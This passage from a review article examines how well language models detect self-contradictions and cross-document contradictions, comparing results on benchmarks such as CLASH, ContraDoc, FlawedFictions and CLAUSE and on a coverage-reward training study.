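| Government | Mistral Large 3.2 | 77 | 48 | 71 | 19 |
| Government | Llama 4 Maverick | 74 | 31 | 69 | 14 |
| Government | Phi-4 | 92 | 214 | 65 | 9 |
| University (50 planted) | GPT-5.1 | 43 | 29 | 43 | 6 |
| University | Mistral Large 3.2 | 40 | 37 | 40 | 11 |
| University | Llama 4 Maverick | 40 | 46 | 41 | 44 |
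| University | Phi-4 | 50 | 506 | 32 | 13 |

Context greatly reduced false flags in seven of the eight cases, though the models usually missed a few more contradictions. Phi-4, the smallest of these models, had accepted every candidate when it saw only the clauses. The exception was Llama 4 Maverick on the university collection, where false flags fell only from 46 to 44. When Maverick saw ten clauses on either side instead of five, its precision rose from 48% to 72%, while its recall fell from 82% to 78%.

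The precision figures are somewhat inflated because Sami and colleagues did not count a flag as false if either clause in the flagged pair closely matched a planted clause or the clause that the planted one was written to contradict. They reasoned that such flags were a side effect of planting contradictions. Some may be real conflicts, but others may be ordinary mistakes.

The verifier did worse when it could search for further evidence while judging a pair. Its best F1 was then 69% on the government collection and 73% on the university one, compared with 84% and 87% for GPT-5.1 with fixed context. According to Sami and colleagues, searching brought in unrelated text that the model used to explain away real conflicts.

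Detailed instructions for each type of contradiction helped some small models. With them, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) found 68% of the government contradictions, up from 6%. On the university collection, however, the same instructions lowered precision for all three small models tested.

An NLI model did worse than GPT-5.1 as a verifier, scoring an F1 of 61% on the government collection and 47% on the university one. It classified each pair without context and rarely detected conflicts over authority or timing.

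### CLASH's results for each kind of contradiction

On the government collection, the verifiers found 82–94% of self-contradictions but only 55–59% of cross-document contradictions. On the university collection, they found 85–89% of self-contradictions and 74–83% of cross-document contradictions. These ranges seem to cover only the three larger models, because Phi-4 found too few contradictions to fit them.

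The ranges and the totals in the table together give exact counts for GPT-5.1. On the government collection, it found 48 of 51 self-contradictions and 28 of 49 cross-document contradictions, a gap of 37 percentage points with a margin of error of about 15. On the university collection, it found 24 of 27 and 19 of 23. That gap is 6 points, with a margin of about 20, so it could easily be due to chance. The clearest evidence that self-contradictions are easier to detect in pair verification therefore comes from one collection, which is not public.

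The earlier steps of the pipeline cannot explain all of the government gap. Retrieval and screening lost eight planted contradictions. Even if all eight were cross-document contradictions, GPT-5.1 still received the other 41 and accepted only 28 of them (68%). By contrast, it accepted at least 94% of the self-contradictions it received. For most of the pairs it wrongly rejected, GPT-5.1 classified the two clauses as governing different situations.

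The main problem with the comparison is how Sami and colleagues wrote the planted clauses. They rewrote each cross-document clause in the vocabulary of the policy that would contain it, so that the two conflicting clauses would not share the same words, but they do not describe doing this for self-contradictions. A model might therefore miss more cross-document contradictions because of their wording, even if the document boundary itself has no effect.

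One result from the retrieval tests is consistent with this explanation. A keyword search, which relies on shared words, placed a matching clause in its top 20 results for 98% of the university contradictions but only 78% of the government ones. The gap between the two kinds of contradiction was also much smaller for the university collection, where shared words were evidently more useful for finding matches. Two collections are too few to establish a pattern, but rewriting some of the self-contradictions in the same way would test the explanation directly.

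Sami and colleagues also rated each planted pair as obvious or subtle. If most of the cross-document pairs were subtle, that could explain part of the gap between within-document and cross-document pairs, but not all of it. On the government collection, the models found 12 to 22 points fewer of the subtle pairs than of the obvious ones. If subtlety were the only cause, the gaps between within-document and cross-document pairs could be no larger than that, but they were 23 to 37 points.

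### Searching whole documents instead

Sami and colleagues also compared CLASH with whole-document prompting on self-contradictions. Whole-document prompting had recall above 90% but precision below 14%, and its F1 was between 20% and 23%. CLASH's F1 on the same self-contradictions was between 64% and 81%.

CLASH did better here because it raised fewer false flags, not because it found more contradictions. On the government collection, which had 51 planted contradictions, the whole-document approach would have given a reviewer roughly 300 or more false flags. Sami and colleagues describe checking unmatched flags by hand only for CLASH, so a few of these may have been real contradictions already in the policies.

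Gokul and colleagues found the opposite failure, with many misses and, in most cases, few false alarms. Their yes/no question may explain part of the difference, because a model can just answer "no", whereas a request to list all the self-contradictions in a policy may suggest that there are some. The government policies also averaged only about 18 clauses each, so there was little text to search.

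In other whole-document tests, models also report false contradictions and miss real ones. *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) tested language models on identifying logically conflicting statements in privacy policies. Only 18 of the 120 contradictions the models reported were real, a precision of 15%. Fifteen of those 18 came from one combination of model and prompt, so a different setup would usually have missed them.

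In *ContraVis*, Sante, Lima and colleagues (2026) planted five contradictions in each of four contracts, which ranged from 15 to 55 pages. A model given the contract text found three of the five in each of the two shorter contracts but only one in each of the two longer ones. The researchers then gave the same model groups of related paragraphs, which they had linked through cross-references and similar content, and it found three or four in every contract. Total detections rose from 8 to 15 out of 20, and flags that did not match a planted contradiction rose from 6 to 13. The test is small, but it suggests that results on short policies overstate how well whole-document prompting finds contradictions in long documents.

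Grouping can also help find contradictions that were not planted. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) looked for conflicting rules in the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. They extracted 405 rules, which form more than 80,000 pairs, and sorted them into 32 groups by topic and level of authority. A language model then examined each group. It could report a conflict only if it described a situation in which both rules applied and explained why the surrounding text did not resolve the conflict. The researchers confirmed five of the 13 conflicts it reported. This precision of 38.5% was the highest of the six methods they compared. One of the conflicts involved a user who asks for comments to be added to code that contains a syntax error. One rule requires leaving the rest of the code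 unchanged, while another requires code that runs.

### Searching between two documents

Searching for contradictions between documents is also difficult. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, Hossain and Karmaker (2026) gave 14 open-weight models two accounts of the same event or topic, such as two news articles or two reviews of a scientific paper. The models had to extract every pair of clauses that conflicted, every pair that agreed, and every clause with no counterpart in the other account. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, had an F1 of 48.6% for conflicts, compared with more than 75% for clauses with no counterpart.

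Even the smaller models were much better at telling whether two sentences agreed or conflicted when Hossain and Karmaker supplied the pair, so much of the difficulty was in finding the right pair. Studies that supply the pairs can therefore compare how easily models recognize each kind of contradiction, but not how easily they find it.

Hossain and Karmaker compiled the answer key with language models, so the scores call for some caution. On a sample of 100 pairs of accounts, the key had precision and recall above 90% when compared with one person's annotations. They also credited an extracted clause only if its wording was close enough to the answer key's, so models had to do more than say whether a conflict existed.

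### Contradictions in longer passages

A candidate pair can be two paragraphs instead of two sentences, but the model then has to find the conflicting statements within them. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) tested how much the extra text matters. Its system checks each newly uploaded passage against similar passages from other files. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, judges whether each pair conflicts, and the user decides what to do about any conflict.

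The test compared the openings of 300 Wikipedia articles, averaging 4.5 sentences, with passages of one to six claims. In half of the pairs, the article supported every claim. In the other half, it contradicted exactly one. GPT-4o mini detected 85.3% of the contradictions when the contradicted claim stood alone and 84.3% when five consistent claims accompanied it. The extra claims increased false alarms from 22 to 56 of the 300 consistent pairs, and precision fell from 92.1% to 81.9%.

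The result depended heavily on the prompt. A second prompt restricted the same model to reporting conflicts in which the passages gave mutually exclusive values for the same attribute of the same thing in the same period. With this prompt, recall fell from 86.3% for a single claim to 52.0% for six. Zahweh and colleagues suggest that this prompt led the model to settle on one pair of claims and overlook the others.

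In a separate test on single sentences, the model wrongly flagged as contradictory 11.3% of the pairs in which the evidence supported the claim and 30.7% of those in which the evidence neither supported nor contradicted it. False alarms seem especially likely when two passages share a topic but make no comparable claims. This pattern may also apply to the cross-document pairs in LegalWiz.

Zahweh and colleagues also created revised versions of 100 documents by replacing some names and other details, then uploaded both versions. GPT-4o mini detected 78.7% of the conflicts in the passages that reached it, with a precision of 95.1%. The conflicts it missed were typically between passages that were identical except for one name or number, a difference the model identified but classified as unimportant.

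### Contradictions that people did not plant

The same model did worse on real contradictions. Zahweh and colleagues tested it on 190 pairs of contradictory passages from Wikipedia, and it detected 67.4% of them. It found 75.2% of the explicit contradictions but only 53.6% of those that required reasoning. The system would have caught only 59.5% overall, because some pairs were too dissimilar for it to compare.

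Many of these pairs probably started out as contradictions within one document, although they look like contradictions between documents. They come from *WikiContradict*, which Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024) built from passages that Wikipedia editors had tagged as inconsistent. Two of the three tags mark conflicts within one article, and according to the annotators' instructions, the two passages often come from the same article. The annotators copied the passages and replaced unclear references such as "she" with names, so that each passage made sense alone. The 67.4% figure therefore mixes both kinds of contradiction, and Zahweh and colleagues do not report them separately.

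Their own system would miss contradictions like these in a user's files, because it skips pairs of passages from the same file, which are expected to overlap.

All 190 pairs were contradictory, so they cannot show how often the model raises false alarms. Hou and colleagues tested this with other models on 48 of their examples. They asked the models whether two passages contained conflicting information that could lead to different answers to a given question. GPT-4 correctly identified the conflict in about 90% of cases. When the researchers edited the passages to remove the conflict, GPT-4 correctly recognized only 44% as consistent. It often reported conflicts that were not there, even though the question indicated where to look.

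Sami and colleagues searched for contradictions in the original policies by reviewing CLASH's unmatched flags. They also ran the system on 27 volumes of US Defense Department personnel policy, which have 2,449 clauses and no planted contradictions. Four language models voted on each flagged pair, and the researchers checked the remaining candidates against the source documents. They confirmed five contradictions:

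- Two university policies require different forms for reporting discrimination.
- One university regulation says that employees without permanent status can be dismissed without the right to file a grievance. Another lets them file one if the university has misapplied a regulation.
- A university regulation says that employees must be "in pay status" to receive any pay increase, but also promises employees returning from unpaid leave the mandatory increases granted while they were away.
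- Two Defense Department volumes set different performance requirements for a bonus.
- Two Defense Department volumes give conflicting instructions on whether people on a reemployment list or military spouses have priority in hiring.

Of the five contradictions, only the one about pay increases is within a single document, and it is debatable because an employee who has returned from leave is back in pay status and could receive the increases then. The five cases show that CLASH can find real contradictions, but not what share of them it finds, because nobody knows how many others these policies contain. They also don't show whether contradictions are more common within documents or between them, because CLASH and the four models that voted may have missed one kind more often.

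## Tests on one document at a time

Few studies compare the two kinds of contradiction, but many test how well models find contradictions within one document. These tests cannot show which kind is easier to find, but they do show how much a score depends on the question asked, the type of contradiction and the age of the model, all of which varied between the experiments described so far. On ContraDoc, the main benchmark, GPT-4 flagged 8% of the contradictory documents when asked whether each document contradicted itself. In 2026, GPT-6 Sol flagged 69% of the same documents, though it also raised more false alarms.

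### The ContraDoc documents

Li and colleagues collected 449 contradictory and 442 consistent documents from news, Wikipedia and stories. The documents are 100 to 2,200 tokens (words or parts of words) long, so the longest have very roughly 1,600 words. GPT-4 wrote the contradicting statements, then reworded them so they were not just the originals with a few words changed. Each new sentence was either added to the document or swapped for the original, and a program kept only the versions that still read smoothly.

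Two people checked each edited document, with the original statement and the planted one highlighted. They confirmed that the document contradicted itself and labeled the type of contradiction and the distance between its two parts. Li and colleagues then reviewed the disputed cases. The contradiction is within one sentence in 73 documents. Its parts are up to four sentences apart in 220 documents and further apart in 155.

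The consistent set contains unedited documents and some edited ones that both annotators judged free of contradiction. The edits were meant to create contradictions, so models may wrongly flag these documents more often than ordinary text.

### GPT-4's scores with increasing help

Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 on four tasks that gave it progressively more help. The false-alarm figures below come from their published precision and error rates.

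| Task | Contradictory documents | Consistent documents wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Answer yes or no | 8.0% flagged | About 1 of 442 |
| Answer yes or no, and quote the evidence | 39% flagged, 35.6% with the planted sentence quoted | About 24 of 442 |
| List five suspicious sentences, knowing that there is a contradiction | 70.2% with the planted sentence listed | Not tested |
| Find the sentence that contradicts a given one | 77.2% with the right sentence found | Not tested |

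The second task differs from the first mainly in asking for evidence, yet GPT-4 flagged about 175 contradictory documents, compared with 36 in the first. It answered "yes" more often, but it was not guessing, because about 139 of the additional flags were correct and only about 23 were false. It also quoted the planted sentence in 92.7% of the documents it correctly flagged.

In the third task, GPT-4 was told that the document contained a contradiction, so it no longer had to decide whether one existed. It also had five guesses at the planted sentence. The jump to 70.2% therefore reflects the hint, the extra guesses and the removal of the yes/no decision. When the planted sentence was among the five guesses, its average position was 1.79, near the top of the list.

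Even so, for at least 62% of the contradictory documents (70.2% minus 8.0%), GPT-4 must have listed the planted sentence after failing to flag the document in the first task. A model that scores low on a yes/no question can therefore still have some ability to locate the problem. However, it might list a sentence because it reads oddly, without recognizing what it contradicts.

The fourth task requires much less searching. In a document of 38 sentences, GPT-4 had to compare the given sentence with 37 others instead of considering 703 pairs. It still failed in nearly a quarter of cases. This result is not directly comparable with the 70.2% because GPT-4 now had to find the other half of the contradiction, so it could not succeed just by noticing that the planted sentence was odd.

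The answer format also affected GPT-3.5, a weaker model. It quoted the planted sentence for 16.8% of contradictory documents when it had to follow a fixed format. When Li and colleagues let it answer freely on a small sample, it identified the right evidence in 27.8% of cases, but it often listed wrong evidence too.

### Which contradictions GPT-4 found

Li and colleagues broke down the scores for the five-sentence task by type. A document can have more than one type, so the counts add up to more than 449.

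| Type | Example of a conflict | Documents | Found by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | All donors are aged 20 to 45, but one donor is 70 | 65 | 87.7% |
| Negation | A woman donated a kidney, but never donated one | 87 | 85.1% |
| Content | The kidney went to a stranger, but also to a close friend | 288 | 74.7% |
| Relation | Two people are married, but also siblings | 25 | 72.0% |
| Factual | A road is in New York, but also in California | 54 | 66.7% |
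| Opinion | A doctor praises a project, but also dislikes it | 101 | 61.4% |
| Causal | Someone slams a door, and this opens it | 36 | 55.6% |
| Emotion | Rescuers search worriedly, but also happily | 86 | 50.0% |

GPT-4 was best at detecting contradictions that involved numbers or plain denials and worst at detecting those about emotion. This may partly explain why it found 82.0% of the contradictions in Wikipedia articles but only 62.4% of those in stories. About 40% of the stories had a contradiction about emotion, compared with 5.3% of the Wikipedia articles.

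Document length made little difference. GPT-4 found 64.0% of the contradictions in documents of up to 500 tokens and 68.1% in those of more than 1,500.

GPT-4 found contradictions more often when their parts were farther apart, the opposite of what Li and colleagues expected. It found 89.0% of the contradictions whose parts were more than four sentences apart, 63.2% of those up to four sentences apart, and 50.7% of those within one sentence. The 38-point gap between the first and last groups has a margin of error of about 13 points, so chance cannot explain it.

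Li and colleagues warn against concluding that distance itself makes contradictions easier to detect. They argue that the type of contradiction matters more than its location, and the types are unevenly spread across distances and kinds of document. But type is unlikely to be the full explanation, because GPT-4 found distant contradictions at a slightly higher rate than contradictions of even the easiest type. Results from a newer model suggest that how the contradictions were planted may also matter.

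### How people did

Li and colleagues gave 150 of the documents, half of them contradictory, to people who had not helped to check the dataset. One person read each document, answered yes or no, and quoted the evidence. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Contradictory documents flagged (of 75) | Flagged with the planted sentence quoted | Consistent documents flagged (of 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
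| People | 27 | 20 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 30 | 26 | 7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 31 | 8 | 23 |

Li and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 can outperform people on this task. The evidence is weak, because GPT-4 led by six documents, or 8 percentage points, and the margin of error is about 15 points. The task is hard for people, who missed nearly two thirds of the contradictions. Li and colleagues suggest that readers lose track of details in long documents, and cite psychological studies in which people often missed contradictions in unfamiliar texts, particularly when the conflicting statements were far apart.

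### Newer models on ContraDoc

GPT-4 is an old model, and its scores are weak evidence of how current models perform. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Sol on all 891 documents. The model gave a verdict and a probability for each document, but no explanation. It flagged 69% of the contradictory documents and 13% of the consistent ones. The people in the earlier test had almost the same false-alarm rate, 10 of 75, but flagged only 36% of the contradictory documents. The comparison is approximate because the people read a sample of the documents and also had to quote evidence.

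These figures may understate what GPT-6 Sol can do. It averaged about two seconds per answer, which leaves little time for extended reasoning, and Liu and colleagues tried only one prompt.

The hardest types of contradiction were the same for GPT-6 Sol as for GPT-4. It flagged 90% of the documents with a negation or numeric contradiction, 71% of those with a content or factual contradiction, and 40% of those with a contradiction about opinions or emotions.

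Detection depended even more clearly on how the contradiction was planted. GPT-6 Sol flagged 93% of the documents in which a contradictory sentence was added, but only 53% of those in which one replaced the original sentence. Replacements often create a less direct conflict because the original statement is no longer in the document.

This difference could also account for GPT-4's results on distance. An added sentence normally contradicts another sentence, so nearly all contradictions within one sentence must come from replacements. If most distant contradictions come from added sentences, they would be easier to detect for a reason unrelated to distance. The dataset is public, so researchers could test this by comparing results across distances separately for each method.

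Gokul and colleagues added text to documents and left the original sentence in place. Their best model flagged 45.4% of the document sets that contained a self-contradiction. GPT-6 Sol scored 93% on added sentences, which suggests that a current model might do far better on their test, although their models had to read several documents at once.

GPT-6 Sol's stated confidence was a poor indicator of its mistakes. Across all five kinds of error that Liu and colleagues studied, it stated at least 90% confidence in 88% of its verdicts overall and in 69% of its wrong ones.

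Decision models choose between fixed answers instead of writing text. The best one tested on ContraDoc, from Perplexity, flagged 55% of the contradictory documents and 5% of the consistent ones, at less than 1% of GPT-6 Sol's cost. It flagged 91% of the documents with an added sentence but only 32% of those with a replacement, where the contradictions are less direct.

### Plot holes in short stories

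Finding a contradiction in a story often requires working out what an earlier fact implies. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) tested this in *Finding Flawed Fictions* with FlawedFictions, a benchmark of plot holes. They define the type of plot hole they studied as a statement that the rest of the story shows to be false, given what readers can be expected to know.

They made each flawed story as follows:

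1. A language model divided a story by a human author into three acts and listed facts established in the first.
2. The model rated how much each fact mattered to the plot. The researchers kept moderately important facts, because changing a trivial one might have no effect and changing a central one might make the story nonsensical.
3. A model rewrote the whole story as if one of these facts were false.
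4. The researchers joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.
5. A model examined the changed lines five times, and the story stayed in only if the model found a contradiction at least four times.
6. At least three people judged each remaining story, and a majority had to agree that the plot hole was real.

For example, the first act might establish that a character cannot swim, while the later acts come from a version in which the character can. The contradiction may then appear only in the character's actions.

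People accepted about 70% of the stories that reached them. The final benchmark has 207 flawed stories and 207 originals, averaging 731 words. A second set has 200 longer stories, which average 2,703 words, and 97 of these stories are flawed.

The table shows how often each model gave the right yes/no answer and how often it fully succeeded. To fully succeed on a flawed story, a model had to identify at least one sentence on each side of the contradiction. On a consistent story, it only had to say that there was no error.

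| Model | Short stories: right answer | Short stories: full success | Long stories: right answer | Long stories: full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no error" | 50% | 50% | 51% | 51% |
| GPT-4o, chain of thought | 64% | 58% | 56% | 42% |
| o1, medium effort | 70% | 65% | 61% | 53% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 55% | 52% | 53% | 46% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 63% | 47% | 45% | 7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 67% | 56% | 35% |
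| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66% | 55% | 49% | 29% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 73% | 66% | 54% | 37% |
| People | 76% | 68% | Not tested | Not tested |

On the short stories, Claude 3.5 Sonnet roughly matched nine undergraduates studying English, who each judged part of a sample of 50 stories. The students had higher precision than the best models but lower recall, and their mistakes usually came from overlooking a detail. The models more often reported plot holes that were not there. They mistook a character's bluff for an inconsistency, miscounted the surviving characters or flagged magic in a fairy tale.

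An NLI model that compared every pair of sentences fully succeeded on only 4% of the short stories. It would have received credit for every original it did not flag, so it must have wrongly flagged more than 90% of the originals. Sentences that seem to conflict in isolation are often compatible in the context of the story.

Every model scored lower on full success with the longer stories. The best, o1, scored only 2 points more than always answering "no error", well within the margin of error of about 7 points. Length made little difference in ContraDoc, but the longest FlawedFictions stories have 4,000 words, and the tasks also differ. In ContraDoc, GPT-4 was told that each document had a contradiction and had to name only one of the contradictory sentences.

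Extra reasoning had mixed effects. Raising o1's reasoning effort from low to high changed its scores on short stories by 2 points or less. For o3-mini, higher effort improved the yes/no answers on short stories but lowered full success. On long stories, its full success fell from 46% to 7%, so it correctly labeled at most about 15 of the 103 consistent stories. Claude 3.7 Sonnet benefited most clearly, gaining 11 points in full success on short stories with extended thinking. Ahuja and colleagues found that reasoning models often settled on a supposed plot hole and kept generating arguments for it.

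### Contradictions in long fiction

Newer models can find some contradictions in texts many times longer than these. In *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026), researchers added pairs of contradictory statements to AI-written stories of 10,000 to 100,000 words. The second statement was always in the part of the story the model was told to check, and the first could be anywhere before it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, reported all 120 contradictions, including some whose statements were about 100,000 words apart.

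In an earlier trial, by contrast, a weaker model's detection rate fell from 93% in stories of 10,000 to 20,000 words to 53% in stories of 50,000 to 100,000 words. Whether detection declines with length therefore depends on the model.

The planted statements were explicit and conspicuous, so finding them was much easier than finding a plot hole that follows from a character's actions. The model also raised many false alarms. The researchers added 24 pairs of consistent statements as controls, and the model reported 25% of them as the type of contradiction under test. It reported 79% as some kind of error, most often a change in style caused by the added text.

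Models may also report too few contradictions when a long text contains many. In another check, DeepSeek-V4-Flash searched whole AI-written stories for inconsistencies that nobody had planted. It reported an average of 3.7 per story at 20,000 words and 9.3 at 100,000 words, so stories five times as long produced only two and a half times as many reports. There was no complete list of the real contradictions, so it is unclear how many the model missed.

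### Contracts and rules

In legal documents, a passage can conflict with another passage or with the law. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) introduced both kinds of conflict into real contracts from two existing collections, CUAD and ContractNLI, producing more than 7,500 altered contracts. Gemini models wrote and screened the changes. Three language-processing researchers then checked a quarter of the changes and accepted 98.6% of those they checked.

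CLAUSE divides each kind of problem into ambiguities, omissions, misused terms, structural flaws and inconsistencies. Only the inconsistencies within a contract clearly match the definition of a self-contradiction. A contract with a missing term, for example, may be defective even if none of its statements conflict.

In the first task, models judged whether a contract contained any discrepancies. The table shows the results for internal inconsistencies in the CUAD contracts. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

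| Model | Altered contracts flagged | Unaltered contracts flagged (derived) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 51.7% | 83% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.5% | 74% | 53.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.1% | 95% | 47.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.8% | 88% | 39.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged nearly every contract, so its high recall is not evidence that it can detect contradictions. Strangely, three of the four models flagged unaltered contracts more often than altered ones, GPT-4o mini by about 31 points. Real contracts may contain discrepancies of their own, but this cannot explain the pattern, since the altered versions would usually contain them too.

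According to the paper, models received both the original and the altered documents for this task. It is unclear whether they saw the two versions together or one at a time, so these scores are a poor measure of how well models check a single contract.

Accuracy was nearly the same for conflicts with the law, within about 2 points for each model on both collections. In another task, models saw only altered contracts and had to say whether each had an internal problem, a conflict with the law or no problem. For inconsistencies in the CUAD contracts, accuracy was 51% to 55%. If the two kinds of problem were equally common, a model would get 50% by always choosing the same one. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better on the ContractNLI contracts, with 73%.

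The difference between the two kinds was clearer when models had to justify their answers. Conflicts with the law require knowledge from outside the contract, and every model named the right law in fewer than 14% of cases. Roy Choudhury and colleagues found that adding one worked example to the prompt reduced missed problems but increased unmatched flags.

A newer model also did badly when it had to search a real set of rules. Xie and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 the entire OpenAI Model Spec and asked for inconsistencies. It reported 16 when given a single prompt and nine when run as an agent that could work through the document in steps. Two reviewers rejected all 25. The same model had found five real conflicts when it received groups of related rules and had to justify each report.

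The model often detected a tension between two passages but missed a nearby exception that resolved it. The real conflicts were also less obvious than most planted ones. For example, under one rule, output intended for another program should follow the instructions without comment, but under another, the model should point out false premises. These rules conflict only in some cases, such as when a developer asks for just the translation of a sentence that calls Canberra the capital of New Zealand.

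### Scientific papers

Scientific papers are longer than most ContraDoc documents and require specialist knowledge. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 AI conference papers, one per altered copy. They first had a model map the connections between each paper's claims, evidence and methods. They then changed passages at different distances from a main claim, measuring distance by the number of connections on the map rather than the number of sentences.

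AI reviewing systems were less likely to catch a contradiction the further it was from a main claim. Gokul and colleagues similarly found that most models did better when the contradicted sentence was important. A system that writes a review may detect a minor contradiction but leave it out, so the decline may not be due only to weaker detection.

Human raters examined 50 of the planted contradictions and judged that 34% did not fit with the neighboring sentences, though only 8% obviously sounded like AI. Teo and colleagues acknowledge that this could make planted contradictions easier to recognize than genuine errors.

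Two other 2026 tests cover errors of all kinds, so they give only a rough idea of how well models find contradictions in papers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 caught 59 of 100 errors planted in ten papers. The newer Claude Opus 4.8, using extended thinking, caught 52, but the difference could be due to chance.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test with 357 errors planted in astrophysics and machine-learning papers. Claude Opus 4.7 found between 37% and 72% of them, depending on the papers and the setup. The best systems found 57% to 73% of the subtle errors, while some open-weight models missed nearly all errors, including blatant ones.

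Results on real contradictions are worse, though they come from somewhat older models. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 models with a human evaluator on full biomedical papers. The models missed most of the contradictions the evaluator had found, including one about which mice an experiment had used. Some models also reported contradictions that did not exist. But Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 found six real ones that the evaluator had missed.

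## What changes in prompting and training reveal

The tests described so far show how often models miss self-contradictions, but not why. An experiment can test a possible cause by changing it. If models miss contradictions because they skip sentences, for example, a model that considers more sentences should miss fewer. Researchers have tried such changes through prompts, training and procedures that question the model several times. They studied almost only self-contradictions, so their results are only indirect evidence of how well models detect these compared with contradictions between documents.

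### Step-by-step reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting made Llama-3.1-8B answer "yes" far more often on ContraDoc but barely changed its accuracy. Chen and colleagues gave the same test to Qwen-2.5-7B, another small model, then trained both in two stages. The false-alarm rates below follow from their precision and recall figures.

| Model | Version | Contradictory documents flagged | Consistent documents flagged (derived) | Difference |
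|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Plain prompt | 18.3% | 13% | 5 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chain of thought | 70.1% | 66% | 4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | After first training stage | 69.9% | 52% | 17 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | After both stages | 68.3% | 43% | 25 points |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Plain prompt | 44.7% | 30% | 14 points |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Chain of thought | 54.1% | 42% | 12 points |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | After first training stage | 59.7% | 44% | 16 points |
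| Qwen-2.5-7B | After both stages | 58.6% | 37% | 22 points |

The difference between the two rates measures how well a model tells the two kinds of document apart. Chain-of-thought prompting did not increase this difference for either model, but training did.

Even so, Llama's additional "yes" answers were not all guesses. In the judge-then-find task, it quoted the planted sentence in 43.2% of the contradictory documents with chain-of-thought prompting, up from 10.0% without it. Two sentences picked at random from a 38-sentence document would include the planted one about 5% of the time. But Llama also reported a contradiction in two thirds of the consistent documents. This suggests that it had trouble judging whether a suspicious sentence conflicted with another, as well as trouble searching.

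### Answers that change between runs

With chain-of-thought prompting, the models often gave different answers when they read the same document again. Chen and colleagues ran the test repeatedly and compared every pair of runs. Their consistency score is the average share of documents on which the model was right in both runs or wrong in both. Llama scored 58.5% on the yes/no question, compared with about 50% for random answers.

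High consistency is not always a good sign, since a model that answers "no" to everything is perfectly consistent. Both models were more consistent with the plain prompt, probably because it produced fewer "yes" answers.

Chen and colleagues attribute the variation to incomplete reasoning. They read the models' reasoning and found that it covered some of the relevant sentences in one attempt and different ones in the next. In their example, a plot summary says that Conan refuses the pirate Bêlit's invitation to join her as her mate, then describes the two raiding the coast together and continuing their romance.

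Llama correctly answered "yes" but quoted the wrong evidence. It cited the statements that Bêlit spares Conan because he impresses her and that survivors of their raids curse both their names. It concluded from the curse that the two were enemies. Llama skipped the sentence about the refusal, as the explanation predicts. But it also misread the sentences it discussed, and considering more of the document would not necessarily prevent that.

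### Training a model to cover the document

To test their explanation, Chen and colleagues trained the models to refer to more of each document:

1. They created training documents from short stories and fictional articles. DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, inserted, replaced, deleted or swapped sentences to create contradictions. The researchers discarded versions that had become noticeably less fluent, and a language model checked the rest. This produced 2,754 contradictory and 4,276 consistent documents.
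2. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, examined some of these documents. The researchers kept its reasoning only when it reached the right verdict, then trained Llama and Qwen to imitate 2,928 of these answers.
3. They used reinforcement learning on 2,000 other documents. The model wrote several answers for each document, a formula scored them, and training made the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

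Some of the training documents do not contradict themselves under the strict definition. In one example, a gardener notices that some plants are wilting and decides to water them less. Deleting the sentence about the wilting leaves the decision unexplained. Chen and colleagues count this as a contradiction, but no two of the remaining statements conflict.

The score in the third step was the sum of three rewards. The coverage reward is the share of the document's sentences that the model refers to in its reasoning:

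R_cover = |S_covered| / |S_total|

Here |S_covered| is the number of sentences the model refers to in its reasoning, and |S_total| is the number in the document. Sentences are numbered, and the model can refer to a single sentence or a range. If it refers to [1-3], [7] and [10-15] in a 40-sentence document, it covers 10 sentences, so the coverage reward is 10/40, or 0.25.

The format reward is 1 if the answer has the required layout and 0 otherwise. For a consistent document, the accuracy reward is 1 for "no" and 0 for "yes". For a contradictory document, it is 0 for "no", −1 for "yes" with the wrong evidence, and up to 2 for "yes" with correct evidence, depending on how many of the conflicting sentences the model quotes. The penalty makes "no" the safer answer when the model suspects a contradiction but cannot identify it.

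### What the coverage reward achieved

Chen and colleagues also trained both models without the coverage reward, so its effect can be isolated. The table shows results on the judge-then-find task, where a "yes" counts as correct only if the model quotes the right evidence. For the models trained without the reward, the last two columns are calculated from the published F1 and accuracy.

| Model | Coverage reward | Sentences covered | F1 | Contradictory documents with correct evidence | Consistent documents flagged |
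|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 24.9% | 45.0% | 41% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 84.9% | 48.2% | 45% | 43% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | No | 26.8% | 43.7% | 39% | 40% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Yes | 87.9% | 44.5% | 39% | 37% |

Skipped sentences do not appear to be the main cause of missed contradictions. When coverage more than tripled, Llama correctly located contradictions in only about 19 more of the 449 documents, and Qwen located no more than before. Qwen's small improvement in F1 came entirely from fewer false alarms.

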